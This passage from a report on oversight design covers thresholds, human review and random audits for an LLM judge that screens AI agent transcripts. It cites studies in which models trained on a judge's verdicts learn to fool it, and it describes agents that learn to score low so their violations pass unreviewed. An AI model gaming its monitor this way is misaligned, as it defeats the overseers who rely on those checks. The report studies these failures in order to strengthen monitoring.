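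*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) measured this on school maths problems. A small open model wrote answers, judged them without seeing the solutions, and learned to prefer the ones it had accepted. A separate check compared its answers with the correct ones but was not used in training.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the judge accepted | 72% | 94% |
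| Answers that were correct | 21% | 20% |
| Wrong answers the judge accepted | 65% | 91% |
| Wrong answers that three judges from different developers all accepted | 44% | 65% |

The judge accepted about 96% of the correct answers both before and after, and by the end its verdict was almost useless for telling whether an answer was right. Requiring three judges to agree helped, but most of the wrong answers still got through.

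Zhou kept accuracy low on purpose by making the model answer without reasoning first. The gap between the judge's pass rate and true accuracy can't exceed the share of answers that are wrong, so more accurate models have a lower limit on the gap. When the models could reason and were right 76 to 88% of the time, the gap was only 9 to 13 percentage points.

Larger studies found the same tendency. Brown-Cohen and Kenton of Google DeepMind report in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that every model they trained directly on a language model's verdicts learned to fool that judge. The judge's scores kept rising while true accuracy peaked and then fell. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) checked their trained models with a stronger judge. It detected that the models were fooling the training judge when that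 judge gave scores without reasoning, but when the training judge did reason, the models learned outputs that fooled the stronger judge too.

This kind of gaming doesn't produce a cluster just under the boundary, because training can push scores far past it. Suppose a fifth of the violations that score 0.10 or more in the running example drop to 0.002. Violations that pass automatically rise from 17 to 50 a day, while transcripts scoring 0.10 or more fall from 600 to 567. The company might think its agents had become safer. Widening the gray zone wouldn't be worthwhile, because violations would still make up only 0.6% of the lowest group. The sign of this gaming is a pass rate that rises while accuracy on an independent check stays flat.

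A judge that works out its own answer first is harder to fool. When Zhou's judge had to commit to an answer before using the model's, it accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers. When it was only prompted to recompute the answer and compare, it accepted 71.9%. This works well for maths, where two answers either match or don't. A judge of transcripts could write its own account of what the log shows before it reads the agent's explanation, but Zhou's results don't show how much that would help.

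Brown-Cohen and Kenton added a second model, a critic, that argued against each solution. This recovered about 45% of the accuracy lost by training on a judge's verdicts instead of the true answers. But the critic also learned to fool the judge, so the researchers had to limit the length of its arguments.

### Escalating to avoid blame

People who screen cases may send too many onwards if they get into trouble only for what they miss. US authorities fine banks for failing to report money laundering but not for reporting innocent customers. In Takáts's model, a bank reports a transaction that looks harmless once the expected fine exceeds the cost of a report. The bank therefore stays selective only if

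fine ≤ cost of a report / (chance of laundering × chance that the authorities discover it).

Suppose a report costs 50 dollars, one harmless-looking transaction in 1,000 is money laundering, and the authorities would discover a tenth of the cases that banks don't report. A bank will then report everything if the fine is above 500,000 dollars. In 2004, AmSouth Bank paid 50 million dollars. When a bank reports everything, investigators can't use its reports to decide where to look. In the model, successful prosecutions then fall to the same level as if banks reported nothing.

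US data fit this account. The number of suspicious activity reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000 and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined. The US agency that collects the reports complained of "defensive filing", in which banks reported transactions regardless of how suspicious they were. But enforcement changed in many ways after the September 2001 attacks, so we can't conclude from these trends that fines caused the decline.

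Evidence from Italy suggests that pressure on banks doesn't always backfire. In *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) compared reports before and after inspections. Banks filed more reports after an inspection, especially if the authorities then took action, and the increase wasn't limited to low-quality reports. Unlike a fine for a missed case, which punishes only the outcome, an inspection lets the authorities examine how a bank chooses what to report.

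The same incentive could make a gray zone far too wide. Suppose an outside contractor sets the lower boundary in the running example and pays 500 for every violation that passes without review, but nothing for reviews. The contractor would send all 10,000 transcripts to reviewers. With the example's imperfect reviewers, this would cost the company 94,500 a day instead of about 30,400. Takáts proposes lower fines and a fee for each report. If the contractor had to pay 5 per review, its best lower boundary would be 0.01, which sends the same groups to review as the company's boundary of 0.019.

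### Limits on "undetermined" results

Laboratories that examine cells under a microscope have a label for samples they can't call normal or abnormal. In cervical screening, the usual one is "atypical squamous cells of undetermined significance", and thyroid samples have a similar category. This label protects the laboratory from wrongly calling a sample normal or abnormal, but it gives the doctor and patient little to act on, so professional guidance limits its use.

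| | Recommended limit | How laboratories compare |
|---|---|---|
| Cervical samples: atypical cells | 5% of patients | Median 5.6%, range 1.1% to 13.3% |
| Cervical samples: ratio of atypical to definitely abnormal results | 3 | Median 1.5 to 2.0, depending on how the laboratory prepares samples |
| Thyroid samples: undetermined | 10% of samples | 1% to over 20% |
| Thyroid samples: ratio of undetermined to malignant results | 3 | 4.74, then 2.98, at one centre |

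The cervical limits come from *Evaluation of the Oncogenic Human Papillomavirus DNA Test with Liquid-Based Cytology*, a Belgian study. The range comes from a survey cited in *Diagnostic Yield and Performance of a Large Population-Based Cervical Cancer Screening Program*. At least half of the surveyed laboratories exceeded the 5% limit. Henry and Roberson (2023) report newer data, from 2021, in which a tenth of laboratories used the "undetermined" label for more than 11.7% of samples prepared with one common method.

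A laboratory with a high rate may be avoiding blame, or it may have higher-risk patients. The ratio partly corrects for this, since higher-risk patients also have more definite abnormalities. The ratio can also be too low. The Belgian study cites a suggestion that a ratio below 1.5 may mean a laboratory is missing abnormal cells.

The two kinds of limit can conflict. *Prevalence of Atypia of Undetermined Significance (AUS) in Thyroid Fine Needle Aspirations* (Ozcan, Gagnon and colleagues, 2025) describes a centre where the undetermined share rose from 10.3% to 24.7% in under four years. After the centre adopted new definitions, the share fell to 19.7% and the ratio to 2.98. That ratio was acceptable, but the share was almost twice the limit. A laboratory could also lower its ratio by calling more samples malignant, so the ratio shouldn't be the only check.

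An independent test can show whether an "uncertain" label is justified. *Atypia of undetermined significance and ThyroSeq v3 positive call rates* compares pathologists at one laboratory, who called between 9.9% and 36.8% of thyroid samples undetermined. A genetic test was positive for 24% of the undetermined samples overall, but the rate for individual pathologists ranged from 13% to 35.6%. A low rate suggests that a pathologist is labelling benign samples as undetermined. A company can similarly calculate what share of the cases escalated by each person or model turn out to be violations. If the escalation rate rises while that share falls, it is a sign of defensive escalation.

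### Helping a case over the line

Graders may change a score to make a case pass. New York's high school exit exams, the Regents, have important pass marks at 55 and 65 out of 100, and for years teachers graded the exams of students at their own school. Dee, Dobbie and colleagues studied the New York City results in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* (2019).

A smooth curve fitted to the rest of the distribution gave an estimate of how many students should have received each score near the pass marks. Too few scores fell just below the pass marks, and a matching excess fell at or just above them. Between 2004 and 2010, teachers raised about 44% of the scores that would otherwise have fallen just short, or roughly 6% of all core-subject exams. Students couldn't have aimed for these marks, because only graders had the charts for converting points into final scores.

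A rule meant to improve accuracy had made manipulation easier. Teachers had to score maths and science exams again if the first result was between 60 and 64. This gave students who had narrowly failed a second chance, but nobody rechecked those who had narrowly passed. When the state ended this rescoring in 2011, manipulation fell by about 80%. In 2012, teachers from other schools took over the grading at central locations, and manipulation disappeared.

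School ratings and teachers' bonuses didn't explain the pattern. Dee and colleagues think teachers mostly wanted to help their students. Raising a student's score increased their chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points. But it also lowered their chance of meeting the requirements for a more advanced diploma by about 10 points, perhaps because these students moved on without having learned the basics.

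Texas automatically rescores essays just below a performance level, which is also a one-sided check. Scorers with no connection to the students have less reason to be generous, but the state should still look for a gap in scores just below each level and a spike just above it. A company whose reviewers rate violations on a scale should do the same around any score that leads to a penalty, and have reviewers recheck cases on both sides of that score without knowing the first result.

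### Closing the gray zone or hiding behind it

A judge's operator can also gain from badly placed boundaries. In the running example, the cheapest gray zone costs 6,000 a day in reviews. A department that pays for reviews but not for mistakes could save that money by closing the gray zone. The extra misses and false alarms would cost the rest of the company about 14,800 a day.

If a company is gaming its threshold, the escalation rate may follow staffing or the budget instead of the mix of cases. Overloaded reviewers are a good reason to narrow the gray zone, so this pattern doesn't prove abuse, but the company should record why it moved the boundary. If the rate always falls near the end of a budget period, someone should check what happened to the cases that reviewers no longer saw.

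An operator could also use uncertainty as an excuse to obstruct people. In *Confidential Guardian*, Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025) imagine a lender that wants to turn away certain applicants without openly rejecting them. The lender trains its model to be unsure about that group and sends them to a slow review with demanding paperwork, which many will abandon.

Researchers have shown that it is technically possible to lower a model's confidence for a chosen group without reducing its accuracy. In one test, they lowered a credit model's confidence for people under 35 with low credit scores who wanted a loan for home improvements. The model's accuracy for this group stayed at about 94%, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the change. The study doesn't show that any real lender has done this.

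This manipulation leaves the model underconfident, meaning it is right much more often than its confidence implies. The credit model's average calibration error rose from 0.9% to 2.9%, and it was about 11% at the confidence level the researchers had targeted. An auditor can detect this with a set of test cases. The researchers also built a cryptographic method that proves the reported confidence comes from the deployed model without revealing how the model works. The audit becomes unreliable if the test cases include too few people from the targeted group. A poor result isn't proof of abuse, since models that nobody has manipulated can also be badly calibrated.

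The operator of a content judge could delay a group's posts in the same way. An auditor should therefore compare escalation rates and waiting times between groups, and check whether reviewers clear one group's posts much more often than the judge's scores would predict.

### Secret and random thresholds

Keeping a threshold secret makes it harder for people to stay just under it. But Hardt and colleagues warn that secrets leak, and that outsiders can often learn a rule from its results. Suppose a bank had a secret reporting limit somewhere below $10,000, and a customer could tell whether each deposit had triggered a report. The customer could find the limit to within $100 in seven deposits by halving the remaining range each time.

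A vague standard has a similar weakness. The US rules leave "suspicious" undefined so that launderers can't plan around a definition. Takáts notes that this leaves banks uncertain too, which probably adds to defensive reporting. Secrecy can also exclude the wrong people. New York hid its conversion charts from students, but the teachers who changed the scores could see them. A secret boundary also gives no protection if developers train a model on the judge's verdicts, because the training reveals what the judge accepts.

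Random selection near the boundary makes small score changes less useful for avoiding review. With a fixed boundary at 0.02, lowering a score from 0.021 to 0.019 cuts the chance of review from 100% to zero. If the chance instead rises steadily from zero at 0.01 to 100% at 0.03, the same change cuts it only from 55% to 45%. The system must make the random choice once per case, though. If someone can submit the same post again whenever it goes to review, a 50% chance of review gives them an 87.5% chance of getting through within three attempts. Random selection near the boundary also doesn't catch cases whose scores have moved far below it.

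### How many audits deter cheating

Random audits can reach those cases because they ignore the judge's score. Suppose cheating gains *g*, detection costs the cheat *L*, and auditors check a share *a* of cases and recognise a share *d* of the violations they check. Cheating doesn't pay if *a* × *d* × *L* is at least *g*, so the company needs to audit a share of at least

*a* = *g* / (*d* × *L*).

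If cheating gains 10, the penalty for getting caught is 500 and auditors recognise every violation, the company must audit at least 2% of cases to deter cheating. The table shows the audit rates needed when auditors are less reliable, using detection rates from earlier sections. The last column applies each audit rate to the 8,500 transcripts a day that score 0.002.

| Violations that auditors recognise | Audit rate needed | Audits a day |
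|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2% | 170 |
| 80%, the example's reviewers overall | 2.5% | 213 |
| 43%, the same reviewers on violations that the judge missed | 4.7% | 395 |
| 13.6%, the testers who approved commands in Claude Code | 14.7% | 1,250 |

The 43% figure is the most relevant to the running example, because audits of passed transcripts look for violations that the judge missed. If an agent's explanation convinces every auditor, neither a higher audit rate nor a larger penalty helps. Auditors, like reviewers, then need evidence that the agent didn't write.

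The company must also be able to impose the penalty. A spammer who can open a new account in a minute loses almost nothing when a platform closes the old one. If a spammer gains 10 from spam and loses only 8 when caught, even auditing every post won't deter them.

Severe penalties are dangerous when violations are rare. Only 0.2% of the 8,500 lowest-scoring transcripts contain violations. If auditors wrongly flag 5% of harmless transcripts, 170 daily audits would produce about eight false accusations a day and find a real violation about once a week. The company should therefore investigate further before it imposes a penalty of 500.

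A larger penalty reduces the number of audits needed. With a penalty of 5,000, perfect auditors would need to check only 0.2% of cases. That reasoning applies to someone who knows they are cheating, but Takáts's banks are honest and uncertain, and higher fines make them report more innocent customers. A company that wants its screeners to escalate carefully should check the quality of their decisions both to escalate and not to escalate, instead of raising the penalty for a miss.

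The prospect of an audit deters the people who train and deploy an AI agent, but it may not deter the agent itself. Developers can build a penalty into training, and in Zhou's control experiment, rewarding correct answers instead of the judge's approval prevented the inflated pass rate. But if developers train on the audit results, the audit is no longer an independent check, so they need to keep some of those results out of training.

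### Who should set the boundaries

The department that pays for reviews shouldn't set the thresholds alone, because it can save money by letting mistakes through. New York's experience, although it concerned graders rather than budgets, supports giving such decisions to people without a stake in the result. But independence from the budget isn't enough, because a safety team that answers for every miss and pays nothing for reviews has the same incentive as the banks to escalate too many cases. Whoever sets the thresholds should therefore answer for misses, false alarms and the cost of reviews together, and someone else should choose the cases to audit.

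## Auditing the cases no person sees and moving the thresholds

Without audits, the company in the running example would learn nothing about the 8,500 transcripts a day that pass automatically. Suppose people eventually label all the remaining transcripts correctly. Among those, 165 of the 183 violations scored 0.10 or more, so the judge appears to catch 90% of violations. The true figure is 82.5%, because another 17 violations passed automatically. The judge's false-alarm rate also appears too high, because it gave a score of 0.10 or more to a third of the harmless transcripts that people checked, but to only 4.4% of all harmless transcripts.

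In medicine, this is called verification bias, and it arises when a test result influences who gets the more definitive test. Cecil, Kosinski and colleagues studied 2,688 patients who had a heart scan for coronary artery disease in *The importance of work-up (verification) bias correction*. Only 471 went on to have angiography, an X-ray examination of the arteries. Among those 471, the scan had detected 98% of the patients with the disease but cleared only 14% of those without it. After correction for the bias, the figures were 82% and 59%, so the scan missed 18% of patients with the disease, not 2%.

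*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) illustrates the correction with an invented example. Of 100 patients with an abnormal scan, 75 have a biopsy and 50 of those have cancer. Of 400 with a normal scan, 40 have a biopsy and 5 of those have cancer. Among patients who had a biopsy, the scan found 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. The correction assumes these patients are typical of everyone with the same scan result, which gives about 67 cancers in the abnormal group and 50 in the normal group and lowers the sensitivity to 57%.

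One diagnosis can change the corrected sensitivity considerably when few people with normal results have the definitive test. If two of the 40 biopsies had found cancer, the corrected sensitivity would be 77%, and if only one had, it would be 87%. The correction also fails if doctors chose those 40 patients because of other worrying signs. A company can avoid both problems by auditing a large enough random sample of its automatic decisions.

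Audits can also reveal that a judge doesn't work. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes a panel of language model judges at Meta that looked for failures by customer service agents. The panel had been in use for over a year, and the checks on its components looked acceptable. But its first independent audit found that it was no better than chance at detecting failures caused by the agent itself. Human reviewers working alongside the panel had been making up for this.

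### What appeals and complaints can prove

Companies already have some evidence about automatic decisions from appeals and user reports. These cases are unrepresentative, so they can't show how common errors are, but they can set a minimum for the error rate. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026) gives the example of a platform that removes a million posts and reverses 47,000 of those removals on appeal. If the reversals were correct, at least 4.7% of the removals were wrong. A platform with a target of at most 3% would have missed it, even if 36% of the successful appeals should have failed.

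Confirmed reports of posts that the platform left up give a minimum count of the violations it missed. A low count doesn't show that quality is good, because people may not have noticed the errors or bothered to report them. An AI agent's violation may have no victim who could report it. Only a random audit can estimate how many errors go unreported.

### How to run the audit

1. Give every automatic pass and every automatic block a known chance of selection, and record that chance.
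2. Put the selected transcripts into the reviewers' ordinary queue without the judge's score or verdict, so that reviewers can't tell which cases are audits.
3. Send any case where the reviewer disagrees with the automatic decision to a senior reviewer, who can look for further evidence. Luo and Gao's senior reviewers see both verdicts and the judge's reasoning, but the initial reviewer doesn't.
4. Divide each confirmed error by its chance of selection. An error found in a 1% sample represents 100 errors.

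Suppose the company uses its cheapest gray zone, so the automated judge passes 8,500 transcripts a day and blocks 300. The company audits 1% of the passes and 10% of the blocks for 30 days.

| | Passes | Blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic decisions | 255,000 | 9,000 |
| Decisions audited | 2,550 | 900 |
| Errors found | 5 | 495 |
| Errors that each one represents | 100 | 10 |
| Estimated total errors | 500 | 4,950 |

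The 3,450 audits found 500 errors, a raw error rate of 14.5%. The weighted estimate is 2.1%, because the audit deliberately included a larger share of the blocks, where errors are much more common.

A 1% sample of the passes is 85 transcripts a day. By the sample-size rule given earlier, if the company audits 598 transcripts and finds no violations, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.5% of passes are violations. Auditing that many takes about a week. But the true rate is 0.2%, so the chance of finding none is only 30%. If the sample contains one violation, the company needs about 950 transcripts for the same conclusion, or just over 11 days of audits. With two, it needs about 1,260, or 15 days.

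The company should set the sample size in advance, because extending an audit until the result looks good makes false reassurance more likely. It could also use a method designed for continuous checking, such as the one in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026). In one test, all the automated judges failed in the same way on about 8% of items, but the method's guarantee still held because it depends on the random human audits, not on the judges' accuracy.

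These calculations assume that auditors are always right. If they recognise only 43% of the violations that the judge missed, as in the earlier example, the company needs to audit about 1,400 transcripts without finding a violation, which takes more than 16 days.

Auditors' false alarms distort the estimate even more, because they would far outnumber the real violations auditors find among the passes. A formula can correct for this, but if the company assumes a false-alarm rate of 5% when the real rate is 4.8%, the error in the estimate is larger than the violation rate the company is trying to measure. It is safer to have a senior reviewer confirm every flag.

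An audit of this size reduces savings only slightly. If the company can do only 400 reviews a day, the least valuable ones save just 0.55 each, so replacing 85 of them with audits gives up about 47 a day in savings.

### Sampling more where misses are likely

A simple random sample finds few misses. In an example from *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), 13% of postings belong to the category of interest and an AI system misses 55% of those. A random sample of 250 postings contains only about 18 misses. The company can find more by sampling heavily near the lower boundary or among risky agents, but it then has to weight the results.

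Suppose 500 of the 8,500 passes come from agents that can delete customer data, and these 500 contain 10 of the 17 violations. A uniform sample of 85 passes would include, on average, only five from this risky group. With the same 85 audits, the most precise estimate comes from auditing about 19 transcripts from the risky group and 66 from the rest. Each audited transcript then represents about 26 transcripts if it comes from the risky group and about 121 if it doesn't. This split gives the same precision as a uniform sample of 130, and auditors would find, on average, more than twice as many violations as in a uniform sample of 85.

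Auditing too many risky transcripts and too few others makes the estimate of total misses less precise. If the company audited 80 risky transcripts and only 5 others, its estimate would be no more precise than one from a uniform sample of 13. A single violation among those 5 would add 1,600 misses to the estimate.

Pinterest uses this kind of sampling every day to estimate what share of views go to content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) reports that taking risk scores into account produced 6 to 11 times as many violations per label. In a simulation, sampling in proportion to the risk score narrowed the uncertainty range by about 46%. Using the fourth power of the score instead made the range 2.9 times as wide as using the score itself. Pinterest also gives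 every item at least a small chance of selection so that the sample can include violations that the risk model scores near zero.

### Using the judge's scores to save reviews

The judge's scores can also reduce the number of human reviews needed to estimate overall quality. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) proposes a method in which the judge rates every item and people rate a random subsample. The method estimates quality from the judge's ratings, then corrects the estimate using the weighted differences between human and judge ratings in the subsample. The estimate remains valid even if the judge is poor, because the researcher controls each item's chance of selection.

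Let *n*\* be the number of human ratings needed without a judge, *N* the number of items the judge rates, and *R*² the share of the variation in human ratings that the judge's ratings explain. Kim's variance formula then gives the number of human ratings needed as

*n* = *N*(1 − *R*²) / (*N*/*n*\* − *R*²).

If 200 human ratings would be enough without a judge, 65 are enough when the judge rates 2,000 items and *R*² is 0.70. More judge ratings barely help, because the number of human ratings needed can't fall below 200 × 0.30, or 60.

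The company could reduce its human sample by less, at most 36%, because its judge's scores have an *R*² of about 0.36 across all 10,000 transcripts. Among the 8,500 passes, the scores are all the same, so they can't reduce the sample at all. The method is therefore more useful for measuring average quality than for finding violations that the judge passes.

Kim also considers sampling different groups at different rates. In one example with two groups of equal size, *R*² is 0.8 in one group and 0.3 in the other, and the best design needs 94 human ratings. Sampling both at the same rate would take about 101, while a badly chosen split takes 195. A company without good data on its groups should therefore stay close to equal rates. It should also be cautious about its estimate of *R*², because an overestimate from a small pilot would make the audit too small. Kim's method treats human ratings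 as correct.

### What to monitor

The company should track these measures every week, separately for each important type of agent.

| Measure | A rise may mean | A fall may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation rate | Unfamiliar or more borderline cases | A more confident judge, or agents that have learned to get low scores |
| Share of the judge's verdicts that reviewers overturn | A worse judge or stricter reviewers | A better judge, or reviewers who flag less |
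| Planted violations that reviewers catch | More careful reviewers, or planted cases that are easy to recognise | Tired or rushed reviewers, or harder planted cases |
| Errors found in audits | A boundary that is too loose, or a new kind of violation | Safer agents, or auditors who make the same mistakes as the judge |
| Backlog | More cases or slower reviews | Spare capacity, or reviewers who rush |

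Small audits are slow to reveal a rise in the violation rate. A week's audit of 595 passes contains 1.2 violations on average. If the company raised an alarm whenever it found four or more, it would detect a doubling of the rate in only about one week in five. It should therefore also look at totals over several months.

Pinterest can detect weekly changes of 5 to 6.5% in some policy areas, but it labels 10,000 to 100,000 items a day for each area. A language model does most of this labelling, and people check a random subsample. When an alarm goes off, Pinterest relabels the same items and sends those that most affect the estimate to experts before accepting that the change is real.

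### When reviewers overturn fewer verdicts

In the running example, the judge rates every transcript in the cheapest gray zone as more likely harmless than harmful, so reviewers overturn its verdict whenever they block one, which they do for 8% of the transcripts. Suppose that rate falls to 6%. The table uses invented figures to show two ways this could happen while the queue stays at 1,200 transcripts a day.

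| | Before | Better judge | Tired reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations in the queue | 48 | 16 | 48 |
| Violations that reviewers catch | 80% | 80% | 54% |
| Harmless transcripts that reviewers block | 5% | 5% | 4% |
| Verdicts overturned | 8% | 6% | 6% |
| Violations among transcripts that reviewers clear | 0.9% | 0.3% | 2.0% |

Planted violations can show whether the judge has improved or the reviewers are tired. Alert reviewers would catch about 80 out of 100, while tired reviewers would catch about 54. A senior reviewer can also reread a random sample of the transcripts reviewers cleared. Running the judge again on a fixed set of labelled cases shows whether it has changed.

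More worryingly, the 32 violations that left the queue may have moved below the lower boundary instead of above the upper one. Reviewers would still catch 80% of planted violations, and the queue would look the same as if the judge had improved. But the violation rate among automatic passes would rise from 0.2% to almost 0.6%, and only an audit of those passes would reveal it.

Complete agreement should also raise suspicion. In Luo and Gao's study, human reviewers' labels eventually matched the audit labels on every measure. Luo and Gao concluded that they could no longer measure the reviewers' accuracy, not that it was perfect.

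### When and how to change a threshold

Luo and Gao recommend measuring error rates again after any change to the product, the traffic, the guidelines, the reference labels, the judge's prompt or the underlying model. A company with human reviewers should also review its thresholds when the reviewers' miss rate or the cost of an error changes.

Changes in prevalence are easy to overlook because the judge stays the same. Suppose violations rise from 2% to 4% of transcripts but otherwise look the same. A transcript scored 0.10 now has about an 18% chance of being a violation, by Elkan's correction. With the example's imperfect reviewers, the company should either recalibrate the scores or lower the boundaries, from 0.019 to about 0.009 and from 0.288 to about 0.165.

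Before a new judge or boundary takes effect, the company should run it alongside the old one without letting it decide anything. The company then needs to label only the cases that the two systems would treat differently, because the others don't affect the comparison. Suppose the new system would pass 250 transcripts a day that now go to reviewers. The change would save money if fewer than about 1.9% of those transcripts are violations. If a random sample of 160 of them contained no violations, the company could be 95% confident that the rate is below that threshold.

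A side-by-side test can't show how reviewers or developers will react, so the company should next apply the change to a small random share of traffic. It should keep the audit rates the same during this trial and decide beforehand what result would make it restore the old boundaries.

The person who proposes a change shouldn't be the only one to approve it. Whoever is responsible for the thresholds as a whole should approve it after the people who run the audits have checked the evidence. In an emergency, the operator could widen the gray zone immediately and seek approval afterwards if reviewers have room for the extra cases, but should always wait for the evidence before narrowing it.

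For each change, the company should record:

- the old and new boundaries, and the versions of the judge, prompt and rule
- the reason for the change and the labelled data behind it
- the expected effect on misses, false alarms and reviews
- who approved it, when it took effect and what would reverse it

It should also keep each transcript's score, route and chance of selection for audit. Pinterest stores similar records for every daily sample, so it can trace any published figure back to the items and model versions used to produce it. When it updates the risk model that guides its sampling, it runs the old and new versions and checks that the estimates agree within their uncertainty.

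An algorithm can also move the threshold. In the simplest method from *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026), people review every case below a confidence threshold and a small random share of the rest. The method aims to keep the share of the judge's errors that nobody reviews at a chosen level. If that level is 10%, the random share is 5% and the step size is 0.01, an error found by a random check raises the threshold by 0.17, because it represents 20 errors. An error found below the threshold lowers it by 0.001.

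This works even if the judge's confidence is badly calibrated or the traffic changes, but the guarantee is weak when errors are rare. With these settings, the expected share of unreviewed errors is guaranteed to be within five percentage points of the target only after 2,400 errors. If the company used the method only for the 35 violations a day that its judge would pass if there were no reviewers, reaching 2,400 would take almost ten weeks. The method also assumes that reviewers are always right and ignores how many cases they can handle. The company could use it to suggest changes, but a person should check the reviewers' miss rate and backlog before accepting them.
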